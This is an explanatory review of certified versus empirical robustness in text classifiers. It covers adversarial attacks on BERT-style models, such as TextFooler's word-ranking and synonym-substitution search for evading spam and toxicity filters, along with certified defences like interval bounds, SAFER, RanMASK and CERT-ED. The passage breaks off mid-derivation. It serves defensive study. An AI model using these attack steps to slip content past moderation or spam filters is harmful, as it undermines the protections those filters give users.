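# Certified and empirical robustness of text classifiers under unseen and adaptive attacks

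## What certified and empirical robustness measure

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Email services use classifiers to filter spam, online platforms use them to find abusive posts, and researchers have built others to detect fake news. In all these uses, someone benefits when the classifier makes a mistake, such as letting spam through or leaving an abusive post up. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists misinformation and hate speech among the things an attacker can spread by causing such mistakes. Slight changes to the text may be enough to cause them. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) reports that extra full stops and spaces lowered the toxicity scores that Google's Perspective service gave to comments.

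Much of the research tests classifiers on film reviews and news topics, where few people have a reason to fool them. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) therefore also uses a spam dataset and two datasets of unreliable news.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a sentiment classifier, based on the widely used pretrained language model BERT, that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. With "spotless" in place of "perfect", it rated the sentence as negative with 100% confidence. A human reader would give both sentences the same label, so the second is an adversarial example, a changed text that keeps its correct label but that the classifier gets wrong.

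Either a certificate or a test can support the claim that a text classifier resists changes to its input. A certificate proves, for a single input, that no text in a stated set of changed versions alters the prediction. In a test, somebody attacks the classifier and counts how often it still answers correctly. Papers often report both results as percentages, side by side, although they measure different things.

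### How an attack works

An attack algorithm searches for a changed text that the classifier gets wrong. Morris and colleagues break it into four parts. A goal function tests whether the attack has succeeded, usually by checking for any wrong label. A transformation generates changed texts, and constraints exclude those that stray too far from the original in meaning or grammar. A search method determines which changes to try and in what order.

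TextFooler, the attack behind the "spotless" example, shows the parts at work. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, assume an attacker who can submit texts and read the predicted label with its confidence score, but who knows nothing of the model's structure, parameters or training data. The algorithm deletes each word $w_i$ of a text $x$ in turn and records how far the confidence $F_y$ in the correct label $y$ drops:

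$$I_{w_i} = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus w_i}).$$

TextFooler scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label, plus the rise in the new label's confidence if the deletion changes the label. Starting with the highest-scoring word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, keeps those of the same part of speech, tries each in the sentence, and discards any result that scores too low on similarity to the original text. If any remaining candidates change the label, the attack returns the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most and moves to the next word. On fake-news articles averaging 885 words, the attack reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3%. It changed 11.7% of the words and needed 4,403 queries per article on average.

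A small stock of attacks recurs in published tests, and most of them begin with a similar ranking of words:

- TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms.
- BERT-Attack replaces them with words that BERT predicts for the same position, so that Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, use one copy of BERT to fool another.
- BAE-Insert, from Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, adds a word chosen by BERT to the left or right of an important one.
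- CLARE, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbours into one, at any position.
- DeepWordBug misspells important words, as when Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, turn "heart" into "herat".
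- WordReorder shuffles several consecutive words and leaves the words themselves alone.
- InputReduction deletes the least important words one after another.

Morris and colleagues give InputReduction, unlike the other attacks, its own goal function, separate from ordinary misclassification. Zhang and colleagues still use it as an attack on accuracy, like the rest.

### The perturbation set

A threat model specifies what an attacker may change in a text, how much they may change, and what they know about the classifier. The first two determine the perturbation set, which contains every changed version of a text that the threat model allows.

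Some researchers build this set from synonyms. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, give each word $x_i$ a list $S(x_i)$ of words with similar meaning and allow any combination of choices:

$$B(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S(x_i) \text{ for every } i\}.$$

Such sets grow quickly. A 20-word sentence with five options per word, counting the original, has $5^{20}$ versions, about 95 trillion. Nobody can test them all, which is the practical reason for wanting a proof.

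Huang and colleagues use edit distance instead: the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, here counted in words. Their set contains everything within $r$ edits of the original,

$$B_r(x) = \{x' : \mathrm{dist}(x', x) \le r\},$$

and the certified radius is the largest $r$ that a certificate covers. They illustrate it with a spam message. CLARE had fooled an undefended filter by inserting two words into the message. The defended classifier had a certified radius of three on the same message, so the altered version, two edits away, could not change its answer. A certificate that covered only substitutions would have been useless here, since a single inserted word takes the text out of the set.

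### Three accuracies and their order

Take $n$ test texts $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$ and a classifier $f$. Write $R(x_i)$ for the certified radius at $x_i$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal one when the statement in the brackets is true and zero otherwise. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of texts that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate reaching at least that far:

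$$C(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } R(x_i) \ge r\big].$$

Both conditions matter. A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, and a spam filter can be provably, consistently wrong.

True robust accuracy is the share of texts on which the classifier is right for every member of the set, whether or not anyone can prove it:

$$T(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in B_r(x_i)\big].$$

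For an attack $A$, let $A(x_i)$ be the text that it returns, or $x_i$ itself if the search finds nothing. Empirical robust accuracy is then

$$E(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, call this last figure accuracy under attack. TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT classifier's accuracy from 91.54% to 6.59% on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, which is the share of texts the classifier originally got right that it misclassifies after the attack. In this case it was about 93%.

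If every text that the attack returns lies inside the perturbation set, the three figures have a fixed order:

$$C(r) \;\le\; T(r) \;\le\; E(A).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a correct prediction with a valid certificate stays correct on the whole set. The reverse can fail because a proof relies on bounds on the classifier's behaviour, and loose bounds may give no guarantee for a text even when every allowed change is harmless. The right-hand inequality holds because a classifier that is right on the whole set is also right on the one member that the attack returned. The reverse can fail here because an attack may miss an adversarial example.

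An attack can miss existing adversarial examples for several reasons. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines an attack's search space as the texts that its transformation can produce and its constraints allow. This space may be much smaller than the perturbation set; a synonym attack can reach only a small fraction of all texts within three edits. Within the search space, a search that settles one word at a time ignores most combinations. The attack may also run out of queries. The attack in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) is limited to 200 queries per text during training and 2,000 during evaluation. TextFooler averaged 4,403 queries on long fake-news articles, so a cap of 2,000 would probably cut many searches short on texts of that length.

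Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority answer. Its certificates rest on sampling, so each holds only with a stated probability. Huang and colleagues use 95% confidence. A few false certificates in a large test could therefore occur by chance, without any error in the mathematics.

If an attack goes outside the perturbation set $B_r(x)$, its result can be higher or lower than either $C(r)$ or $T(r)$, because neither contains information about texts outside that set. An attack can go outside the set by making a different kind of change, such as paraphrasing the whole sentence, or by making too many changes of a permitted kind. When TextFooler fooled BERT on news items averaging 43 words, it changed 22% of the words on average. That is nine or ten substitutions, which a certificate for two edits does not cover.

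### An invented example with 100 texts

Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier on 100 texts, using a perturbation set that allows up to two word edits. The certified accuracy is 60%, and the true robust accuracy, which normally can't be known, is 70%. The classifier is correct on 82 texts under an attack confined to the set and on 35 under a paraphrase attack.

The results inside the set sort the texts into four groups.

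| Texts | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct on the whole set, with a certificate | 60 |
| Correct on the whole set, but the proof method finds no certificate | 10 |
| An adversarial example exists in the set, but the attack misses it | 12 |
| Wrong from the start, or broken by the attack | 18 |

Suppose further that the classifier gets 90 of the unaltered texts right. Then 10 of the last 18 were already misclassified before the attack, and the attack caused the other 8 errors. Since 20 of the correctly classified texts had an adversarial example within two edits, the attack succeeded on only 8 of the 20 texts it could have broken. The classifier's actual robustness on the set is therefore 70%, which 82% overstates by 12 points and 60% understates by 10.

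The paraphrase result is consistent with this. Only 35 texts were still classified correctly after paraphrasing, so at least 25 of the 60 certified texts were misclassified. All the paraphrases that caused these errors are more than two edits from the originals, outside the range the certificates cover. The same classifier can therefore be described as 60%, 82% or 35% robust, depending on which measure a paper reports.

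If an attack confined to two edits had left only 55 texts correctly classified, at least five certificates would have failed inside the set they cover. The evaluator would then have to look for an error in the proof or the code, an attack that went outside the set, or unlucky sampling.

### What the attacker knows

A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows about the classifier. Zhang and colleagues note that, within the certified radius, their method's guarantee holds against both black-box attackers, who can only submit texts and read the answers, and white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters. Test results do depend on the attacker's knowledge, and they cover only the attacks the evaluators ran.

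A direct attack searches for adversarial examples by querying the defended classifier. A transfer attack searches on one classifier and then tries the examples it finds on another. Huang and colleagues run both. Their direct attacks use the defended model's confidence scores. Their transfer attacks search on an undefended classifier and keep only the examples that fool it, so the undefended classifier scores 0% in the transfer test by construction. The gap between that 0% and a defended model's score therefore doesn't measure how much the defence improves robustness.

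An unseen attack is one that the defence was neither trained on nor designed for. Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier on texts altered by DeepWordBug, and its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 23.46% to 44.74%. Against TextFooler, which was not used in training, accuracy rose only from 2.23% to 13.42%, and against another misspelling attack it fell from 59.01% to 58.28%. Zhao and colleagues apply the same distinction to a certified defence. They prove robustness to word substitutions but can offer only test results for unseen attacks, such as changes to sentence structure.

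An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets its weak points. Running standard TextFooler against a defended classifier is a direct attack, because the search uses the classifier's outputs, but it isn't adaptive, because the search doesn't exploit how the defence works. An unseen attack need not be adaptive either. For example, a new defence may be unprepared for an old paraphrasing program that wasn't designed to defeat it.

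The main argument for certified robustness is that attackers adapt. Huang and colleagues observe that later attacks routinely break defences that had looked sound, and that a defence supported only by tests guarantees nothing against an attacker who adapts to it. On this view, only a certificate can rule out further successful attacks, at least within the set of perturbations it covers. Those who rely on testing, such as Wang and Lin, argue that a defender should not count on knowing how an adversary will pick synonyms. Wang and Lin prefer general defences, judged by accuracy under attack, to ones that need a synonym list in advance. The two sides disagree about whether real attackers stay within the sets for which proofs exist, and about whether the attacks in published tests are strong enough for withstanding them to be good evidence of robustness.

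## The case for proof: certificates against synonym substitution

The argument for proof is that synonym substitution can produce too many versions of a text to test, and the number grows rapidly with the text's length. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, counted the versions of reviews in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. The median review had $10^{31}$ and the largest count was $10^{271}$. An attack algorithm that makes a few thousand queries tests almost none of them, and adding altered texts to the training data covers hardly more.

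Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, call the contest between attack and defence a "race with adversaries". A proof rules out any successful attack, including future ones, but only for the changes in the perturbation set.

The same paper measures how much an attack can miss by running the classifier on every version of short film-review sentences with up to three typos, where each typo swaps a character for one on a neighbouring key. A single sentence had as many as 1,436,026 versions. One classifier had been trained on adversarial examples from HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's parameters. Its accuracy under HotFlip was 74.9%, but it classified every version correctly for only 25.8% of the texts. HotFlip had therefore missed an adversarial example in about two thirds of the texts it failed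 to break. In one such case, the prediction for "you've seen them a million times" changed from negative to positive when "seen" became "sern".

With synonyms instead of typos, no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, and the two figures were much closer, at 76.8% and 74.6%. How much a test overstates robustness therefore depends on how many versions there are and how well the attack searches them. A better attack than HotFlip would probably have narrowed the gap for typos.

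### Boxes around words

Both 2019 papers get their proofs from interval bound propagation, a way of computing limits on a network's output when its input may vary. A neural classifier represents each word $w$ as a vector $\phi(w)$, a list of numbers. Suppose an attacker may replace the word $x_i$ with any member of its synonym list $S(x_i)$. Jia and colleagues take the vectors of all the members and record the lowest and highest value in each coordinate $j$:

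$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x_i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x_i)} \phi(w)_j.$$

These limits describe a box that contains every allowed word, along with many points that correspond to no word. The method then passes the box through the network, using the limits from each layer to calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer can take.

For example, a unit might compute $2a - b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.5. Its lowest value, from the smallest $a$ and the largest $b$, is $2(0.4) - 0.5 = 0.3$. Its highest is $2(0.6) - 0.1 = 1.1$. If a score above zero means "positive review", no allowed combination of substitutes can change the answer. These two calculations replace a search through all the combinations. In a full network, the evaluator certifies the text if the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every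 other label's highest possible score.

The method's weakness appears when another layer is added. Suppose that layer subtracts $2a$ from the result. The exact answer is $-b$, which lies between −0.5 and −0.1 and is always negative. Interval arithmetic keeps only the two ranges, $[0.3, 1.1]$ for $2a - b$ and $[0.8, 1.2]$ for $2a$, and treats them as independent. It returns $[-0.9, 0.3]$, which is three times too wide and includes positive values, so the certificate is lost even though no attack could succeed.

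Such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Zhao and colleagues tried the method on BERT but reported its certified accuracy as "N.A.", because the bounds grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used shallow networks and expected looser bounds in deeper ones. Jia's group extended the method to the multiplications inside recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The long chain of calculations in these networks can also make the bounds looser. Their recurrent network reached a certified accuracy of 63.0% on IMDB, compared with 74.2% for a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words.

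Jia's attacker may replace every word at once, while Huang's may make at most $\delta$ substitutions. Under Huang's limit, a plain box would be looser than necessary because it would include texts with every word changed. Huang's method instead takes the vectors of all sentences with a single substitution, moves each one $\delta$ times as far from the original, and uses the convex hull of the resulting points, which contains every text with up to $\delta$ substitutions. The corners of this hull give the bounds for the first layer, and later layers use ordinary intervals.

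On a network with ordinary training, none of this certifies much. Jia's standard convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 0.1% on IMDB. Both groups therefore train the network to be provable. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. Jia and colleagues mix the ordinary loss $f$ with $u$, the highest loss that the bounds permit for any allowed text:

$$(1-\kappa)\, f + \kappa\, u,$$

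where $\kappa$ sets the balance. They begin with boxes shrunk almost to a point and let them grow to full size as training proceeds. The network learns to place synonyms close together, so that the boxes stay small.

On 1,000 IMDB test reviews, the convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy of 75.0% under a genetic attack, which repeatedly changes and combines a population of altered texts. True robust accuracy must therefore lie within this 0.8-point range. On SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%, with 75.0% under attack.

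Jia and colleagues also trained a network on randomly altered copies of the reviews. This network had 35.2% accuracy under attack and 0.3% certified accuracy, a gap too wide to show whether the bounds were loose or the attack was weak. Computing 1,000 certificates for the provable network took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

Provable training lowers accuracy on unaltered text. On unaltered IMDB reviews, the accuracy of Jia's convolutional network fell from 89% to 81%. Huang's results show a similar trade-off, and the exhaustive check gives the exact robust accuracy, which is rare in this field. For up to three typos in film-review sentences, the provable classifier's accuracy was 74.2% on unaltered text, against 79.8% for an ordinary classifier, but it was still 73.1% under both HotFlip and the exhaustive check. For up to two typos on AG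 News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, its accuracy was 87.6% without an attack and 87.1% under both HotFlip and the exhaustive check. For up to three synonym substitutions in the film-review sentences, its accuracy was 81.7% without an attack, 77.2% under HotFlip and 76.5% under the exhaustive check.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, later trained a convolutional network with Jia's method and ran five substitution attacks on it. Accuracy was 83.2% on unaltered IMDB reviews and between 77.4% and 81.4% under the attacks. ASCL, a rival defence without certificates, scored 87.1% on unaltered reviews and between 77.5% and 81.5% under the same attacks. The provable network therefore had no advantage against known attacks and was about four points less accurate on unaltered reviews, but it offered assurance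 about attacks that nobody had tried.

### Voting over random synonyms

Interval bounds did not scale to the large pretrained models that most people wanted to use. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead used randomized smoothing, which needs only the classifier's predictions and so works for a network of any depth.

SAFER keeps two lists for each word $x$. The synonym list $S_x$ contains the words that the attacker may substitute for $x$, which are those whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the vector of $x$. The replacement list $P_x$, which the defence uses, holds up to $K$ words that a chain of synonyms links to $x$ ($K = 100$ by default). To classify a text, SAFER makes many copies, replaces every word $x$ in each copy with a random member of $P_x$, and takes the classifier's majority answer.

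The certificate depends on how much these replacement lists overlap. Suppose the attacker swaps "good" for "fine". If the two words share most of their possible replacements, the random copies of the altered text are largely copies that the original text could have produced too. Let $q_x$ be the smallest share of $P_x$ that also belongs to the replacement list of some synonym of $x$. An attacker who may change $R$ words can do the most damage at the $R$ words with the lowest overlap. The vote share of any label then moves by at most

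$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_{x_{i_j}},$$

where the product runs over those $R$ words. In the worst case the winner loses this much and the runner-up gains it. Writing $g(X, c)$ for the vote share of label $c$, $y$ for the correct label and $y_B$ for its closest rival, the text has a certificate if

$$g(X, y) - g(X, y_B) > 2q_X.$$

For a three-word text with overlaps of 0.95, 0.98 and 1, the product is 0.931, so $q_X$ is 0.069 and the winning margin must exceed 0.138. A vote of 80% to 20% has a margin of 0.6, which is more than enough.

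The formula can fail on long texts. If 69 words each have an overlap of 0.99, the product falls below one half, so the required margin exceeds 1 and even a unanimous vote is not enough for a certificate. SAFER can still handle film reviews because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. When a chain of synonyms contains fewer than $K$ words, every word in it has the whole chain as its replacement list, so a swap within the chain leaves that list unchanged.

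A larger $K$ puts more words in this favourable position but makes the random copies stranger. With a convolutional network on IMDB, raising $K$ from 20 to 100 increased certified accuracy from 65.58% to 81.16% and left ordinary accuracy near 88%. At $K = 1000$, ordinary accuracy dropped to 67.54% and certified accuracy to 65.13%. In earlier work, Jia and colleagues followed the chains of synonyms in their own lists through a vocabulary of 50,000 words and found that 19,122 words fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

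SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB with BERT. With a convolutional network on a harder set of Amazon reviews, it reached 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for Jia's method. Ye and colleagues ran no attack on the smoothed classifier, so they did not measure the gap between its certified and attacked accuracy. They ran TextFooler on an undefended BERT, whose accuracy fell from 91% to 20.1%, and reasoned that SAFER's accuracy under the same attack must be at least 87.35%. That follows only if the attack takes its substitutes from SAFER's synonym lists.

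### Noise borrowed from privacy and from image recognition

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) introduces WordDP, which adapts an idea from database security. Differential privacy randomizes a database's answers so that changing one record barely alters the probability of any answer. WordDP treats the text as the database and each word as a record. It samples texts with up to $L$ synonym swaps and averages the classifier's scores on them, giving more weight to samples whose scores are close to the original text's.

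The privacy guarantee limits how far an allowed change can move a label's average score $E_c$, to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ in either direction. The number $\varepsilon$ is a setting, and a lower value means more randomness. Since the leading label may shrink by this factor while a rival grows by it, a certificate requires

$$E_c > e^{2\varepsilon} \max_{i \ne c} E_i.$$

With two labels and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the top label needs more than 73% of the total score for a certificate. At $\varepsilon = 1.5$ it needs more than 95%, and almost no IMDB reviews had a certificate at that setting.

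The paper plots certified accuracy as curves over $\varepsilon$ and $L$ for a small recurrent network on IMDB and AG News. It also reports accuracies of 97.2% and 71.9% under PWWS, an attack that substitutes synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and replaces names with similar names. These percentages cover only texts that had a certificate, so they are not empirical robust accuracies, and the difference between them and the certified accuracies is not meaningful.

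According to the paper, WordDP classified nearly all unaltered AG News items correctly, yet 28% of the certified ones were misclassified under an attack of at most $L$ swaps. Certification is meant to rule out such errors. PWWS may have caused them by using words outside WordDP's synonym lists. SAFER, apparently scored in the same way, kept only 72.7% on IMDB and 64.7% on AG News, which supports this explanation. The proof may also be flawed. It needs the original and the altered text to draw their samples from the same pool, which they do if every word may change. But when $L$ is smaller than the number of words in the text, the texts within $L$ swaps of the altered version differ from those within $L$ swaps of the original.

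Zhao and colleagues combine the two earlier approaches in CISS, short for causal intervention by semantic smoothing. A shallow network first turns the text into a vector. Interval bounds on that network give $\hat{R}$, a limit on how far the allowed substitutions can move the vector. CISS then adds random Gaussian noise to the vector many times and lets BERT vote on the noisy copies. A theorem from work on images guarantees that the vote withstands any shift up to

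$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The text has a certificate if $\hat{R} \le R$. With $\sigma = 1$ and two labels, a vote of 97.7% gives a radius of about 2. Because the interval bounds pass through only a few layers, they stay tight, and the noise handles BERT.

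The method is called causal because its noise is meant to weaken misleading associations between words and labels. Professional reviewers, for example, may both use more jargon and judge more harshly, so a classifier may learn to associate jargon with negative reviews. An attacker can exploit this by adding jargon to a positive review. The certificate follows from the distances and the votes alone, so it doesn't depend on whether this causal account is right.

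Zhao and colleagues tested CISS, SAFER and Jia's interval method with the same substitution lists. They attacked all three with ASCC, which searches blends of the allowed substitutes' word vectors and then converts the result back into words.

| Method and dataset | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy under ASCC (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISS, YELP | 90.58 | 91.72 | 1.14 |
| CISS, IMDB | 76.45 | 78.29 | 1.84 |
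| Interval bounds, YELP | 83.81 | 84.45 | 0.64 |
| Interval bounds, IMDB | 68.60 | 74.80 | 6.20 |
| SAFER, YELP | 80.63 | 80.63 | 0.00 |
| SAFER, IMDB | 69.20 | 69.20 | 0.00 |

The ASCC attack was strong enough to reduce an undefended BERT to 5.68% accuracy on IMDB. For CISS, the gaps between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are small enough to leave little doubt about its true robust accuracy on these synonym lists. The two SAFER rows are odd because the two figures agree to the second decimal. This would require the attack to have broken every correctly classified text that lacked a certificate, which is possible but unlikely. A copied number would produce the same match.

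### A certificate for language models

Large language models are too deep for interval bounds, and many can be accessed only through queries. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses smoothing again. It has a language model rank the input's words by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. It then generates 1,000 variants of the shortened text by replacing words at random positions with near-synonyms. Finally, it groups the variants by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes the majority answer.

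Suppose the shortened text has $n$ words, each variant leaves $s$ of them in place, and the attacker changes $d$. The chance that a variant retains at least one of the attacker's words is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

The certificate requires a winning margin above $2\gamma\Delta$, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, represents how stable the answers remain after synonyms fill the gaps.

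The value of $\gamma$ strongly affects whether a prediction can be certified. With 20 words, 6 of them left in place and 2 changed by the attacker, $\Delta$ is 0.52. At $\gamma = 1$ the margin would have to exceed 1.04, which is impossible, while at $\gamma = 0.5$ it need only exceed 0.52. The certification procedure takes $\gamma$ as an input, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the supplied value.

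CluCERT's proof assumes that the original and altered texts yield the same variant whenever the variant retains none of the attacker's words. This assumption is also hard to reconcile with the method, which draws synonyms from WordNet and similar sources. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so it may change if the attacker has changed that word.

CluCERT's certificates for GPT-3.5, already an old model when the paper appeared, covered an average of 1.58 changed words for film-review sentences, 3.51 for AG News and 1.16 for GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The averages for RanMASK, an earlier method that hides words without filling the gaps, were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. CluCERT tested two attacks on a different model, the small open Vicuna. The stronger attack, TextBugger, succeeded on 41.3% of the film-review sentences and 29.8% of the news items. The gap between certified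 and attacked accuracy can't be calculated from the average number of certified word changes on one model and an attack success rate on another.

### The sentence each certificate proves

For a given text, and with the synonym lists fixed beforehand, the certificates amount to the following statements.

- Jia's interval bounds prove that the classifier gives the same answer however many words the attacker swaps for members of their lists. The proof involves no sampling and so no margin of chance.
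- Huang's prove the same for at most $\delta$ swaps, either of words for listed synonyms or of characters for neighbours on the keyboard.
- SAFER's certificate concerns the majority vote, whatever BERT alone would answer. With a stated confidence, such as 99%, no set of swaps from the synonym lists changes the vote.
- WordDP's claim is that, with a stated probability, at most $L$ listed swaps leave the label with the highest average score unchanged.
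- CISS proves with 99.9% confidence that the vote over noisy vectors stays the same under any number of listed swaps.
- CluCERT's claim is that, with 95% confidence and if $\gamma$ is correct, changing up to $d$ words of the shortened text leaves the vote unchanged. It says nothing about an attacker who alters the full text and thereby changes which words survive the shortening.

All of these certificates depend on a chosen list of synonyms, except CluCERT's, which bounds the number of changed words, and Huang's, which covers typos. A "synonym" here is usually a word whose vector is close to the original word's. Jia and colleagues allow up to eight such neighbours per word and, at test time, use a language model to remove substitutes that would read badly in the sentence. Ye and colleagues allow every word above a similarity threshold.

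Such choices can change certified accuracy more than switching methods does. For a convolutional network with interval bounds on IMDB, Jia's paper reports 74.2%. The SAFER paper reports 79.74% for the same method with its own lists, and Zhao and colleagues, who used Jia's lists without the language-model filter, report 68.60%. SAFER's certified accuracy on BERT fell from 87.35% with its own lists to 69.20% with Jia's. Differences in training and test samples may explain some of these gaps, but certified accuracies are comparable only when they are based on the same lists. An attacker can also use a different list, which is one reason later researchers looked for certificates that need no list.

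## The case for proof: certificates against any few word edits

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, dropped the synonym list because they consider it unrealistic to assume that defenders know how attackers choose synonyms. Attacks such as BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug use no fixed list. Zeng's group therefore limits only how many words the attacker may change and allows any replacement, including a misspelling or an unrelated word.

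A certificate without a substitution list covers replacements with any word, but only in a few places, whereas Jia's interval bounds cover attacks that replace every word of a review at once, but only with substitutes from the lists.

### Hiding words: RanMASK

RanMASK, proposed by Zeng's group, applies randomized smoothing by replacing a fixed share of the words in each copy of the text with a placeholder. The underlying classifier is BERT or its successor RoBERTa. Both were pretrained to predict words hidden by the same placeholder and can often infer what is missing. Zeng's group also trains the classifier on texts with the same share of words hidden.

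The certificate comes from a counting argument. Suppose that a text has $h$ words, that each copy leaves $k$ of them visible, and that the attacker changes $d$. If a copy hides all the changed words, it looks the same whether it came from the original or from the altered text, so the classifier gives the same answer. Only copies that show at least one changed word can differ. Their share is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k},$$

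the same count that CluCERT later used. The attack can therefore take at most $\Delta$ from the winning label's vote share. If the winner still has more than half of the votes after losing that much, no change to $d$ words can alter the answer.

AG News items average 38 words, so hiding 90% of them leaves about four visible in each copy. An attacker who changes four words affects 37% of the copies, and a certificate needs a winning vote above 87%. Changing five words affects 45% of the copies and raises the requirement to 95%. Changing six affects 51%, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified.

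Zeng's group tightens this bound. Some of the copies that show a changed word may have voted for another label from the start, and the winner cannot lose votes that it never had. If $\beta$ is the share of these copies that voted for the winner, the loss is at most $\beta\Delta$, and the text has a certificate when

$$\underline{p_c} - \beta\Delta > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $\underline{p_c}$ is a lower bound on the winner's vote share, estimated from the sample.

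The inequality is sound, but $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) replace $\beta$ with the winner's overall vote share in the journal version of the paper, which has the same title. They found that the two are nearly equal when the changed positions are random, but an attacker does not choose positions at random. For a 38-word item with a winning vote of 92% and five changed words, the approximation leaves the winner with 51%, so the item gets a certificate. But if every copy that shows any of those five words had voted for the winner, the attack could remove the full 45 points and leave only 47%. Setting $\beta = 1$ would rule out this error but give smaller certificates.

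Both versions of the paper report certificates for 1,000 test texts from each dataset. With 90% of the words hidden, at least half of the AG News items were certified against changes to any five words, and accuracy on unaltered items was 91.1%. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the highest median certificate was two words. Reaching it required hiding 70% or 80% of each sentence, which reduced accuracy to 83.3% or 81.4%, from 92.4% when fewer words were hidden.

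These medians seem to be one word too high. The same results include a median of one word on SST-2 with only 20% of the words hidden. At that rate a changed word stays visible in about 80% of the copies, so the attacker could change most of the votes and RanMASK's condition cannot hold. The printed procedure may explain the error, since it raises the number of changed words until the condition fails and then returns the number that failed. When Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK as a baseline for CERT-ED, they also found lower medians on AG News, with two words at an 80% masking rate and four at 90%, where Zeng and colleagues report three and five. The true medians are therefore probably four words on AG News and one on SST-2.

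Results are worse on SST-2 partly because its sentences are short and partly because sentiment can depend on a single word. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text whose only positive word is "love". Once the masking rate passes 50%, most copies no longer contain it. At a 90% masking rate, accuracy on SST-2 fell to 49.6%, no better than guessing between two labels. On AG News, where many words hint at the topic, accuracy was still 85.8% with 95% of the words masked.

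### Deleting words: CERT-ED

RanMASK's guarantee does not cover even a single inserted word. Masking preserves the length of a text, so no masked copy of a 39-word message can match a masked copy of a 38-word one, and the counting argument needs such matches. CERT-ED deletes words instead of masking them. Huang and colleagues adapted it from RS-Del, a 2023 malware detection method from largely the same group, which handled only two labels. Text-CRS also offers certificates for insertions and deletions, but Huang's group calculates that they cover no arbitrary edits in texts of more than two words.

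The procedure has four steps.

1. Split the text at its spaces, delete each word independently with probability $p$, and keep the remaining words in order.
2. Classify 1,000 such copies with a RoBERTa model trained on texts shortened in the same way. The most common label is the prediction.
3. Classify another 4,000 copies. From their votes, calculate a lower bound $\mu_1$ on the leading label's true vote share and an upper bound $\mu_2$ on the runner-up's, which hold together with 95% confidence. If this batch disagrees with the prediction, set the radius to zero.
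4. Otherwise compute the certified radius

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \frac{2 + \mu_2 - \mu_1}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

The radius covers any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even though the random copies are made only by deletion. This works because deletion can reduce two different texts to the same shorter one.

Substitutions show where the formula comes from. Suppose that the attacker replaces $r$ words. With probability $p^r$, a random copy of the original loses all $r$ of the replaced words, and a copy of the altered text loses all $r$ replacements with the same probability. What remains in either case comes from the words that the two texts share, so the classifier votes identically. The votes can differ only in the other $1 - p^r$ of the copies. At worst the leader loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so the leader stays ahead if

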